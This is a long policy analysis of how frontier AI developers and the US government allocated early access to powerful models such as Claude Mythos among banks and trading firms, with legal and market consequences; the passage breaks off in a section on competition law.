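Hedge funds already work closely with Anthropic. ExodusPoint, which manages about $15 billion, is building Claude into the AI platform its staff use for investment research, portfolio management and operations. It chose Claude after testing the leading models, according to Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic*. Anthropic has also worked with Man Group, and with Millennium on an AI risk analyst.

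Nothing in Hedgeweek's account suggests that ExodusPoint got exclusive or early access, and the other partnerships are some evidence against exclusivity. But these funds are well placed to get a new model early if Anthropic releases it to a small group first. They already have contracts, staff who know the product and contacts at Anthropic. The smaller fund in the original example may have none of these and could fall behind without anyone intending to favour its rivals.

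The funds also have reason to fear that an AI company will compete with them. At a venture-capital event, Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, was asked why customers should trust the company not to steal their business, a question Semafor described as being on every chief executive's mind. He called it a fair question and said, "We’re not trying to be kingmakers and we’re not trying to be market replacers." Semafor noted that AI companies say they will not use what they learn from customers to compete with them, but that Anthropic had already launched products for law and design firms.

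Hedge funds have more reason than most customers to worry about what they reveal to an AI developer. A law firm that gives Claude a contract reveals how the firm works, but a fund that asks Claude about its portfolio may reveal what it is about to buy. If the developer also traded for itself, that information could be worth more than the fund's subscription. Even a developer that never looked at customers' data would struggle to prove it, so it could lose many of its financial customers if it started trading. A developer with large hedge fund clients therefore has a commercial reason not to trade.

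DeepSeek is the clearest case of an AI developer with close ties to a trading firm. 桦林舞王 compares Jane Street with High-Flyer, the Chinese quantitative fund behind DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng runs. DeepSeek has published open-weight models that High-Flyer's competitors can download, so it has not kept everything for the fund despite their common control. This is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether High-Flyer gets models before their release or uses versions that DeepSeek never publishes.

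### Could the staff trade with it?

Employees could profit from an unreleased model even if their company never traded. In the earlier example, a fund that trusts a correct forecast of a 0.5% rise earns only about 0.17% on its money, because its own buying pushes up the price. An employee who put $1 million into the same share would hardly move the price, and would make about 0.44%, or $4,400, before the cost of selling. A real model would often be wrong, so the average gain would be smaller. The order would be only 0.2% of a day's trading, so people watching the market probably wouldn't notice it.

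In July 2026, Anthropic was considering requiring all employees to sell their Anthropic stock through preset plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Under these plans, employees sell shares on a schedule fixed in advance, which makes it harder to sell just before bad news. Companies usually reserve them for top executives and some finance and legal staff. The plans would cover only Anthropic stock, so they would not stop an employee from asking an unreleased model which other companies' shares to buy.

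Google's framework discusses misuse by insiders only for the dangerous abilities it tracks, which are weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google considers background checks and limits on access sufficient for now. Those measures might reduce the number of people who could trade with an unreleased model, but they wouldn't stop an employee with legitimate access.

OpenAI's monitoring might help more. By November 2026, the company was monitoring all internal use of its frontier models with tools. According to the company's August description, the system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An employee's request for an analysis of a company's earnings would probably not trigger it. But if the system also kept records of such requests, investigators could later compare them with the employee's trades.

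If an employee traded using an unreleased model, a colleague might notice first. Anthropic has a procedure for staff to report possible breaches of its safety policy, and in early 2026 it added a way to ask about them informally. But nothing in the company's public log suggests that the policy covers such trading, so the colleague would probably have to report it as a breach of confidentiality or of some other workplace rule.

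## What happened when only some banks got Claude Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave several of the largest American banks access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. Most of their competitors did not get access. There is no sign that any bank used the model to trade, but this is the closest precedent for competing financial firms having unequal access to a frontier model.

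Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing important software before attackers could exploit it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it described only as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure.

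The partners were supposed to search their own systems for weaknesses. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones elsewhere, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free usage, or an average of up to about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 organisations, but did not say how it would divide the total.

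### Which banks had it in April

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank executives to the Treasury at short notice. They urged the executives to run Mythos against their banks' systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Regulators class every bank at the meeting as systemically important, which roughly means its failure could endanger the wider financial system. The executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest lenders.

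Over the next two weeks, it emerged that at least six banks had the model. The table draws on Insurance Journal, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026).

| Bank | How its access became public |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Anthropic named it on 7 April |
| Bank of America | Unnamed sources, by 13 April |
| Citigroup | Unnamed sources, by 13 April |
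| Goldman Sachs | Unnamed sources, by 13 April; its chief executive confirmed it that week |
| Morgan Stanley | Unnamed sources, by 13 April; its chief executive confirmed it that week |
| BNY | Its chief executive, on 16 April |

Bank of America had been part of Glasswing from the start, a source told Reuters, although Anthropic had not named it. Other banks may also have had access without anyone reporting it.

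It is unclear how much say the government had in this first round. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before the announcement, and the officials then encouraged the largest banks to use it. But none of these accounts describes an official telling Anthropic which banks to admit. Most likely, Anthropic chose the first customers itself, and the Treasury meeting then helped other very large banks get access ahead of the rest.

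### The complaint about JPMorgan

By 20 April, some banks without access were asking whether more of them should have it, and whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. A source told Reuters that the subject was likely to come up in discussions with the Treasury. JPMorgan declined to comment, and neither the Treasury nor Anthropic immediately responded.

There is no public account of whether any bank went through with the complaint, or of what the Treasury did about it. The Treasury was itself seeking access to the model to look for vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*. Bessent did listen to banks about security, but it is unknown whether he also listened to them about fairness. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that he took a more active role in AI policy after financial institutions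 warned him that advanced models could expose critical systems, including the Federal Reserve's payment network.

The complaint comes from a single unnamed source, who did not explain what the advantage was. The most plausible advantage is time, because many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement and could start fixing flaws before the public knew such a model existed. But if Bank of America was included from the start, JPMorgan was not the only bank to benefit.

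JPMorgan might also have benefited outside security, because it could have used Mythos Preview to write ordinary software more cheaply, including trading software. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic reported that it scored higher than any other model on a range of coding tasks. Anthropic gave its partners the model for security work, and there is no evidence that any bank used it for anything else. But a developer that lends a general-purpose model for one purpose has to check how customers use it.

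On 8 June, two months after the launch, Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to the chief executives of six large banks (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026). She asked what standards the banks had to meet to join Glasswing, besides being systemically important, and how they were sharing their findings with other American financial institutions. One of the six, Wells Fargo, is not on the letter's list of banks with access. Waters wanted a briefing by 3 July, and it is unclear whether she got one.

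### Europe waits

European banks at first expected to wait only a few days. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Four days later, several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters that they knew of no European financial institution that had it. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) then reported that the wait would be days or weeks, while Anthropic checked that it could extend access securely.

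European officials and bankers disagreed about whether limiting access was unfair. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get access but that limiting it was right for now. According to Clubic's *Les USA veulent garder la main sur Claude Mythos*, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, warned that immediate, wide access would be a systemic risk, because attacks using such a model could overwhelm the teams that respond to them.

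In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence, was already using Mythos.

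The fear of misuse had some basis, since a few unauthorised users in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic disputed the other reason, a lack of computing power. Officials including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, believed the company had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. But a company spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks with the government about adding organisations were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

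The White House's objection probably explains part of Europe's wait, but it is hard to say how much because none of these reports gives the number of banks or of European organisations among the 70.

By May, governments were negotiating over places in the tests. After a meeting of eurozone finance ministers on 4 May, the EU's economy commissioner said the European Commission was trying to get European companies, including financial ones, into them. Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, objected to Europe becoming a second-class region, according to EFE's *El Eurogrupo vigilará el impacto de nuevos modelos de IA como Mythos*.

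On 12 May, Japan's three largest banks asked Bessent, who was visiting the country, for access to Mythos. The American side said it would look favourably on the request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported that Bessent had probably told the banks they would get the model, perhaps by the end of May. It is unclear whether they did. The banks' appeal to a US cabinet member suggests that Anthropic was no longer choosing its foreign customers alone.

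The European Central Bank (ECB) tried to limit the damage by getting banks to share information. It supervises about 111 of the eurozone's largest banks, including subsidiaries of JPMorgan and other Wall Street firms, so it oversaw banks with and without Mythos. It called them to a meeting on 26 May. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, hoped the American banks would tell the others what they had learned from testing the model, according to The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026). He had already told euro area banks that lacking access made it more important to act quickly, as CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks* reported.

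Within about six weeks of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the excluded European banks. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* reported that the banks could use it to analyse code and simulate attacks, and described it as a close but not identical replacement for Mythos. Firms denied access to a trading model could probably get a similar one in the same way, if a rival had one and chose to sell it.

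### Wider access from June

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. About five weeks earlier, the White House had opposed adding fewer than half as many. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government in the meantime, so the objection seems to have delayed the expansion without making it smaller. The next day, Figueiredo and Gerace (2026) reported that more financial firms would get the model.

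Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer criterion than the company offered in April: a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

That criterion favours large firms. A local bank with 50,000 customers would be unlikely to qualify, although the company that supplies its software might. Anthropic said that many of the new partners were suppliers whose code many other organisations rely on. A small bank could therefore benefit if its supplier used Mythos, even if the bank had no access itself.

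The US government then restricted access to Mythos 5, a later version, for part of June. By mid-July, Anthropic had begun offering Mythos 5 outside the United States, but the large British banks still had no date for access. Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive who advises the British government on AI in finance, said that very few banks in Britain had access, mainly the local operations of American lenders. Seers reported her remarks in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* on 14 July, 14 weeks after the launch and almost 13 weeks after White had said "in the next week".

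Rees thought Britain should build its own AI and also form ties with AI companies in countries such as France and China. A bank that depends on one foreign developer can lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with the bank.

Some European institutions gained access later. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. It withheld early access from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, although similar American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

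On 6 October, about six months after the launch, Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants under detailed published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers most protective work and is open to individuals as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access is for people who attack systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. Specialized Access is for testing the most critical systems, such as those that transfer money between banks, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

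These rules are much clearer than the April ones. Applicants can see what evidence to provide, and rejected ones can try again after seven days. For everyday defence, a bank of any size can apply if it has the required security controls. But the higher tiers still suit large banks better. To get Red Team Access, a bank needs its own testing team, with a named lead and evidence of the team's skills. A bank that hires outside testers has to rely on the testing firm to apply. Existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic had chosen before it published these rules, moved straight into the Specialized tier and so kept an advantage.

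### How far the comparison with trading goes

When JPMorgan fixes a flaw in its own systems, a rival bank loses nothing directly and may be safer. Banks pay each other every day, so an attack that stopped JPMorgan from making payments would hurt the others too. If the flaw is in software that many banks use, its maintainer can publish a fix that protects all of them. A trading edge, by contrast, is worth less to a firm once its rivals have it. In Kyle's model of a market, a firm that knows a share's value loses more than half its profit when one competitor learns it too.

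By 12 May, large banks were passing on what Mythos found to smaller banks without access, according to several sources in CNA's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*. Some smaller banks might not have used the model even with access. It cost five times as much as Anthropic's best widely available model, and one source said that small banks lacked the processing power to run it.

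The ECB could reasonably ask American banks to share what they had learned about security, but a regulator that asked trading firms to share an AI model's forecasts would be asking them to give away their profits. No hedge fund would send its competitors a list of mispriced shares before buying them, and the list would be worth much less afterwards.

Unequal access to Mythos did create extra risk for the excluded banks, though. Elderson warned that attackers might be able to study a newly published fix and work out the original flaw in about 30 minutes, rather than weeks. If one bank's discovery leads to a fix, a bank that takes ten days to install it is exposed for nearly all of that time. Attackers may also move on to banks with weaker defences. And the flaws Mythos finds in JPMorgan's private code may be of little help to another bank looking for flaws in its own. The excluded banks therefore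 had a real grievance, but it was about this added risk, not about rivals taking their profits.

Anthropic also had a better reason to limit access than the seller of a trading model would have. Each new user of Mythos made it a little more likely that a hacker would get it, which is why even Sewing could support the limits while his own bank was waiting for access. A hedge fund denied a trading model probably wouldn't support such limits. Restricting a trading model to a few firms would usually leave savers worse off, and the risk of herding would be a reason to exclude the largest firms first.

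The public had a reason to want the largest banks to get Mythos first, because a successful attack on one of them could spread trouble through the financial system. That reason doesn't apply to a model used mainly to make money from other traders, though a developer might still start with the largest firms for commercial reasons.

Delay would also matter more if the model could forecast shares. Suppose that Mythos could forecast 100 shares as well as the trading model in the earlier example, and that the six banks in the table had identical forecasts. By Dridi and Germain's formula, each bank would have made about $580,000 a day, or about $40 million over the 14 weeks to mid-July. British banks would have been among the traders who lost that money, and giving them access later would not have returned it. By contrast, a bank that gets Mythos late can still fix a flaw, provided no attacker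 has found it first.

Anthropic took two months to publish a reasonably specific criterion for joining Glasswing and six months to open its Mythos models to applicants under detailed rules. A developer with a trading model six months ahead of its rivals would have lost its lead by then. To treat customers fairly, it would need to write the rules before the first customer got the model.

The London offices of American lenders had Mythos while most British banks did not. A trading model would create the same national divide and could do more harm, because these offices and the British banks trade many of the same currencies and shares. If access followed the nationality of the parent company, the model would move profits from British banks to American ones every day, in a market that British regulators are supposed to keep fair.

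Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos are weaker evidence of whether it would restrict a trading model at all. It already sells its ordinary models to competing financial firms. In November 2026, it said that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500, a ranking of American companies by revenue, were customers, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work*. Barclays was using Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day, and Citadel, which runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, was using it for financial modelling. Financial modelling is much closer to trading than anything the banks were meant to do with Mythos. Anthropic would probably sell a better trading model to the same customers in the same way, unless someone at the company decided that trading skill needed special treatment.

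## Can a government choose the customers or keep the model for itself?

A government might decide that a model's trading skill needs special treatment even if the developer does not. In June 2026, US officials twice cited the danger of hacking when they overrode a developer's decision about who could use a new model. They ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to withdraw both models. They also got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers.

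### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had planned for him to sign it 12 days earlier in front of technology executives, but cancelled the event hours beforehand. Phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly caused the cancellation, according to Lawfare. During the delay, the government's period of early access shrank from 90 days to 30. A 90-day period would have taken up half the lead of a developer six months ahead of its competitors.

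The process starts with a secret test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the result to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence.

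The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so everyone else may wait longer. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues call this a new dependency risk for companies that rely on frontier models but do not build them. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, was more worried that an intelligence agency would help decide which organisations get the most capable models early, with no duty to give Congress even an unclassified summary.

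Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing unit at the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### Shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

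The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

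Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds given in the letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds depended on treating a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

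Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal framework plausible on its face. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The courts may never settle the question, because Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Commerce had partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June by exempting certain trusted partners. In the final settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic was offering the model abroad by mid-July, so officials seem to have relaxed the last condition quickly. The two sides negotiated in private, and the Atlantic Council complained that this left the next company with no clear guidance.

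### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

The government seems to have limited GPT-5.6 without a legal order. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and had planned an open launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company began with roughly 20 customers instead. It did not name them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Even Sol, the most capable of the three versions, had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

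OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the government's role differently. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But Altman wrote in a memo quoted by The Decoder that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

OpenAI agreed to the process but objected to it, arguing that such limits keep the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and foreign partners. It said it had agreed because this looked like the surest route to a wider release. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch.

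### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. He asked which models it covers, who has access to the rules, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

He had made the case at greater length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that no single step created a licence, but that after officials had shut off Anthropic's models, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. He warned that officials could secretly give one political party a new model before an election and refuse the other. He said they could also block one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested.

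The Center for American Progress leans Democratic, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the right, also called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

For a trading model, we can estimate what a favour would be worth. Suppose officials chose 20 firms to have the model from the earlier 100-share example for the whole six-month lead. By Dridi and Germain's formula, each firm would make about $13 million, compared with $625 million for a sole user. A fund could afford to spend a great deal lobbying for a place on the list, and even more lobbying to keep the list short.

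The public would have trouble spotting such a favour, because the government has not published the list of trusted partners or the rules for joining it. Officials finished the framework by the start of August and briefed a few technology companies on it, but told them it would stay private. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued four agencies for the details. On 30 October, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

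The White House has argued that parts of the testing have to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Secrecy is reasonable for the hacking tests, which attackers could learn from, but it is less justified for how officials choose customers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments should review such models before release. She points out that export rules on encryption have long included published thresholds for the strength of a code, while the government kept its own methods classified. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, from Homeland Security News Wire, argued that secrecy can also hurt honest officials and approved companies by exposing them to suspicion of cronyism.

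"Licensing system" seems a fair description of June and early July. The months since are harder to judge. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But neither the companies nor the government has to disclose a review, and it is unclear whether officials had any say in choosing Astra's customers.

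### What Congress might do

Congress could replace these arrangements with a law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They later split it into separate bills, and its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House on 23 July. The act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

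If the bill does not become law before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. But Lau, Frame and colleagues found it unclear what form any action on AI would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

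Market harm would probably fall outside the June draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a model that helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight.

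A hedge fund that used a model to win $1 billion from other investors would not meet this definition. A crash caused by unsupervised AI agents all selling on a fake headline would come closer. But lawyers usually distinguish financial losses from property damage, so even a crash that cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars might not count.

### Would the existing powers reach a trading model?

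The June order applies only to models with advanced hacking skills, so a model that was exceptional only at trading would not be a covered frontier model. But the hypothetical model is general-purpose, and a model that far ahead of its rivals would probably also be unusually good at finding flaws in software. Officials might then help choose its first customers without knowing how well it trades.

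Officials would be choosing customers for a purpose other than trading, since the order describes early access as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. That infrastructure includes banks but not most hedge funds. A large bank could get the model to check its payment systems and find that it also helped the bank's trading desk. The order also directs officials to help community banks get such models where appropriate, but a community bank has little use for an advantage in trading.

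Export controls do not easily cover a trading model. Rozenshtein thinks a model's answers might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. A forecast that a retailer's shares will rise does not help anyone develop or use such an item. The regulation on military intelligence does not cover the model either, unless officials could show that a foreign intelligence service wanted the forecasts.

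The government would have a better case if it feared an attack on American markets. Suppose intelligence officials believed that a hostile state would use the model to find out when the market for US government bonds was most fragile, and then sell heavily. The Commerce Department might call the model an emerging technology essential to national security and bar foreigners from using it. Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user of a public product, but a developer with 20 trading firms as customers could, so this time the order might work as written.

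American funds would then keep the model, and their foreign competitors would lose it. That might reduce the risk of an attack but would do little to prevent herding, because American hedge funds have plenty of money and can borrow more.

A government that wanted to restrict a model purely to protect market stability would probably need a new law. Presidents have used a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for many economic measures, but it requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A new law would have to make harm to markets a reason for restricting a model and give an agency power over the developer as well as traders. It would also need a threshold that a developer could test for, such as the share of daily trading that follows one model's advice.

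The agency would then have to persuade a court that a particular model crossed the threshold. Most of the evidence on AI herding comes from simulated markets. A judge might find that enough to justify limits on automatic trading, but not enough to keep a product from millions of people who want it for other work. Conner wants any such law to make restrictions temporary and open to challenge in court. That would protect developers from favouritism, but if a case took six months, the developer would lose its lead over competitors before the case ended.

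Even a new law might not reach a rival's open-weight model, because Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate such models, according to *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026).

### What financial regulators could do

Financial regulators have strong powers over trading but almost none over a model's release. In an emergency, the Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading or temporarily change the rules for the markets and firms it oversees. It normally cannot order a software company to delay a product. However, a developer that managed clients' money or gave them personal investment advice might need to register.

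The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, offers another possible route. It lets a council of regulators place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure or activities could threaten financial stability. But at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets must come from finance. OpenAI and Anthropic are far below that threshold, although if one of them set up a separate trading company, that company might qualify.

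The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets European regulators oversee technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend, which could include an AI developer. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms temporarily stop using such a supplier. This power is meant for problems such as outages and security failures, so using it against herding would stretch its purpose. It also applies only once firms depend on the supplier, and by then the developer has chosen its customers.

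Controlling how people use the model may be enough to deal with herding. A regulator that limited how much brokers' AI agents could sell in a minute would address the danger directly, and people could still use the model for everything else. But that limit would not help a small fund whose large rival had exclusive access to the model.

### If only governments had the model

Supervisors could use a strong trading model to detect manipulation such as spoofing, in which traders place large orders and cancel them before they trade, to mislead others about demand. American regulators already have a database of orders in shares and options, and a model that understood trading well might find schemes spread across thousands of accounts. Supervisors could also fill a simulated market with copies of the model, as Ross and colleagues did with older models, and see what happens when the copies receive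 bad or false news.

Most of these benefits do not depend on exclusive access. A supervisor can look for spoofing just as well if hedge funds also have the model, and it then has more reason to study the model's behaviour. Exclusive access would help in one way, by preventing manipulators from testing their tactics on the model used to detect them. A model that forecasts prices well may also not be good at catching manipulation, which is a different task.

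Exclusivity would also be expensive for the government, and everyone else would lose the model's other uses. The June order does not let the government take a model from an unwilling developer, and if Congress passed a law that did, the Constitution would probably require compensation. At the revenue rate Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic, a model that raised sales by 10% would bring in about $3.4 billion over six months. The government would have to pay roughly that much for an advantage that supervisors mostly do not need.

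The larger problem is that governments trade in financial markets themselves. Sovereign wealth funds invest for profit, as do the pension funds that American states and cities run for their employees. If "governments only" included those pension funds, the model might benefit a schoolteacher in California at the expense of a shop worker with a private pension. Central banks usually trade for other reasons, such as holding down their currency. A model that predicted how other traders would react could make that cheaper, partly because whoever took the other side of the central bank's trades would get a worse deal.

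Even 30 days of early access, or about 21 trading days, could be valuable to a state that used the model to trade. A sole user of the model in the earlier example would make about $105 million in that time, and the much better forecaster would make about $2.6 billion. A government could return the money to its taxpayers, some of whom would be the savers who lost it, but foreign savers would get nothing back.

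Individual officials could also trade on the model's forecasts for themselves, as a developer's employees could. Even without using the model, an official who knew which listed bank was about to get it could buy that bank's shares.

Federal law bars officials from using non-public information from their jobs for private profit, but it is less clear how this applies to a forecast a model makes entirely from public information. The June order calls for rules on confidentiality, insider risk and use for models that developers share with the government. Those rules might forbid officials from trading on what they learn, but outsiders can't check while the framework is secret.

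### The governments left out

A "governments only" rule could give access to just one government, and the others would have reason to object. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. Eleven days later, the US government cut off all foreigners' access to Mythos 5, the newer version. If the same happened with a trading model, a European regulator might be unable to test a system that American firms were already using in European markets. It could respond by restricting those firms' automated trading or paying for a European model.

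The export controls China proposed on 16 October would cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or a programming interface. By contrast, Washington blocked foreigners from using Fable 5, which stayed on Anthropic's own servers.

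Under the Chinese draft, a London hedge fund could rent a restricted trading model from a Chinese developer but might be unable to run its own copy. It would then have to send its questions to the developer, which might reveal what it planned to buy. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so the fund could still run an older open-weight model privately.

China also published its proposal before finalising it, while Anthropic got a letter that took effect the same day. The difference is reduced by an interim rule that already requires exporters of the listed technologies to register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

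China and the United States both designed their controls to limit what foreigners can get. A Chinese state fund could still trade at home with a model Beijing had restricted, and so could High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. An American hedge fund could do the same with a model Washington had barred foreigners from using, provided it gave its foreign employees no access.

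## Does the law require a seller to treat competing trading firms equally?

American law generally lets a private company sell to one hedge fund and turn away that fund's competitor. Officials can override the company's choice with export controls or similar measures, but they do so for reasons such as national security, not to help a customer the company turned away. To get the model its large rival had just bought, the smaller fund in the original example would have to find an exception to the general rule. Competition law has several, though few fit a trading model well. Securities law has strict fair-access rules, but they apply to other kinds of companies.

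### The right to turn a customer away

In a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate, the U.S. Supreme Court stated the general rule that a private business may decide whom to deal with. The leading modern case is the Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004).

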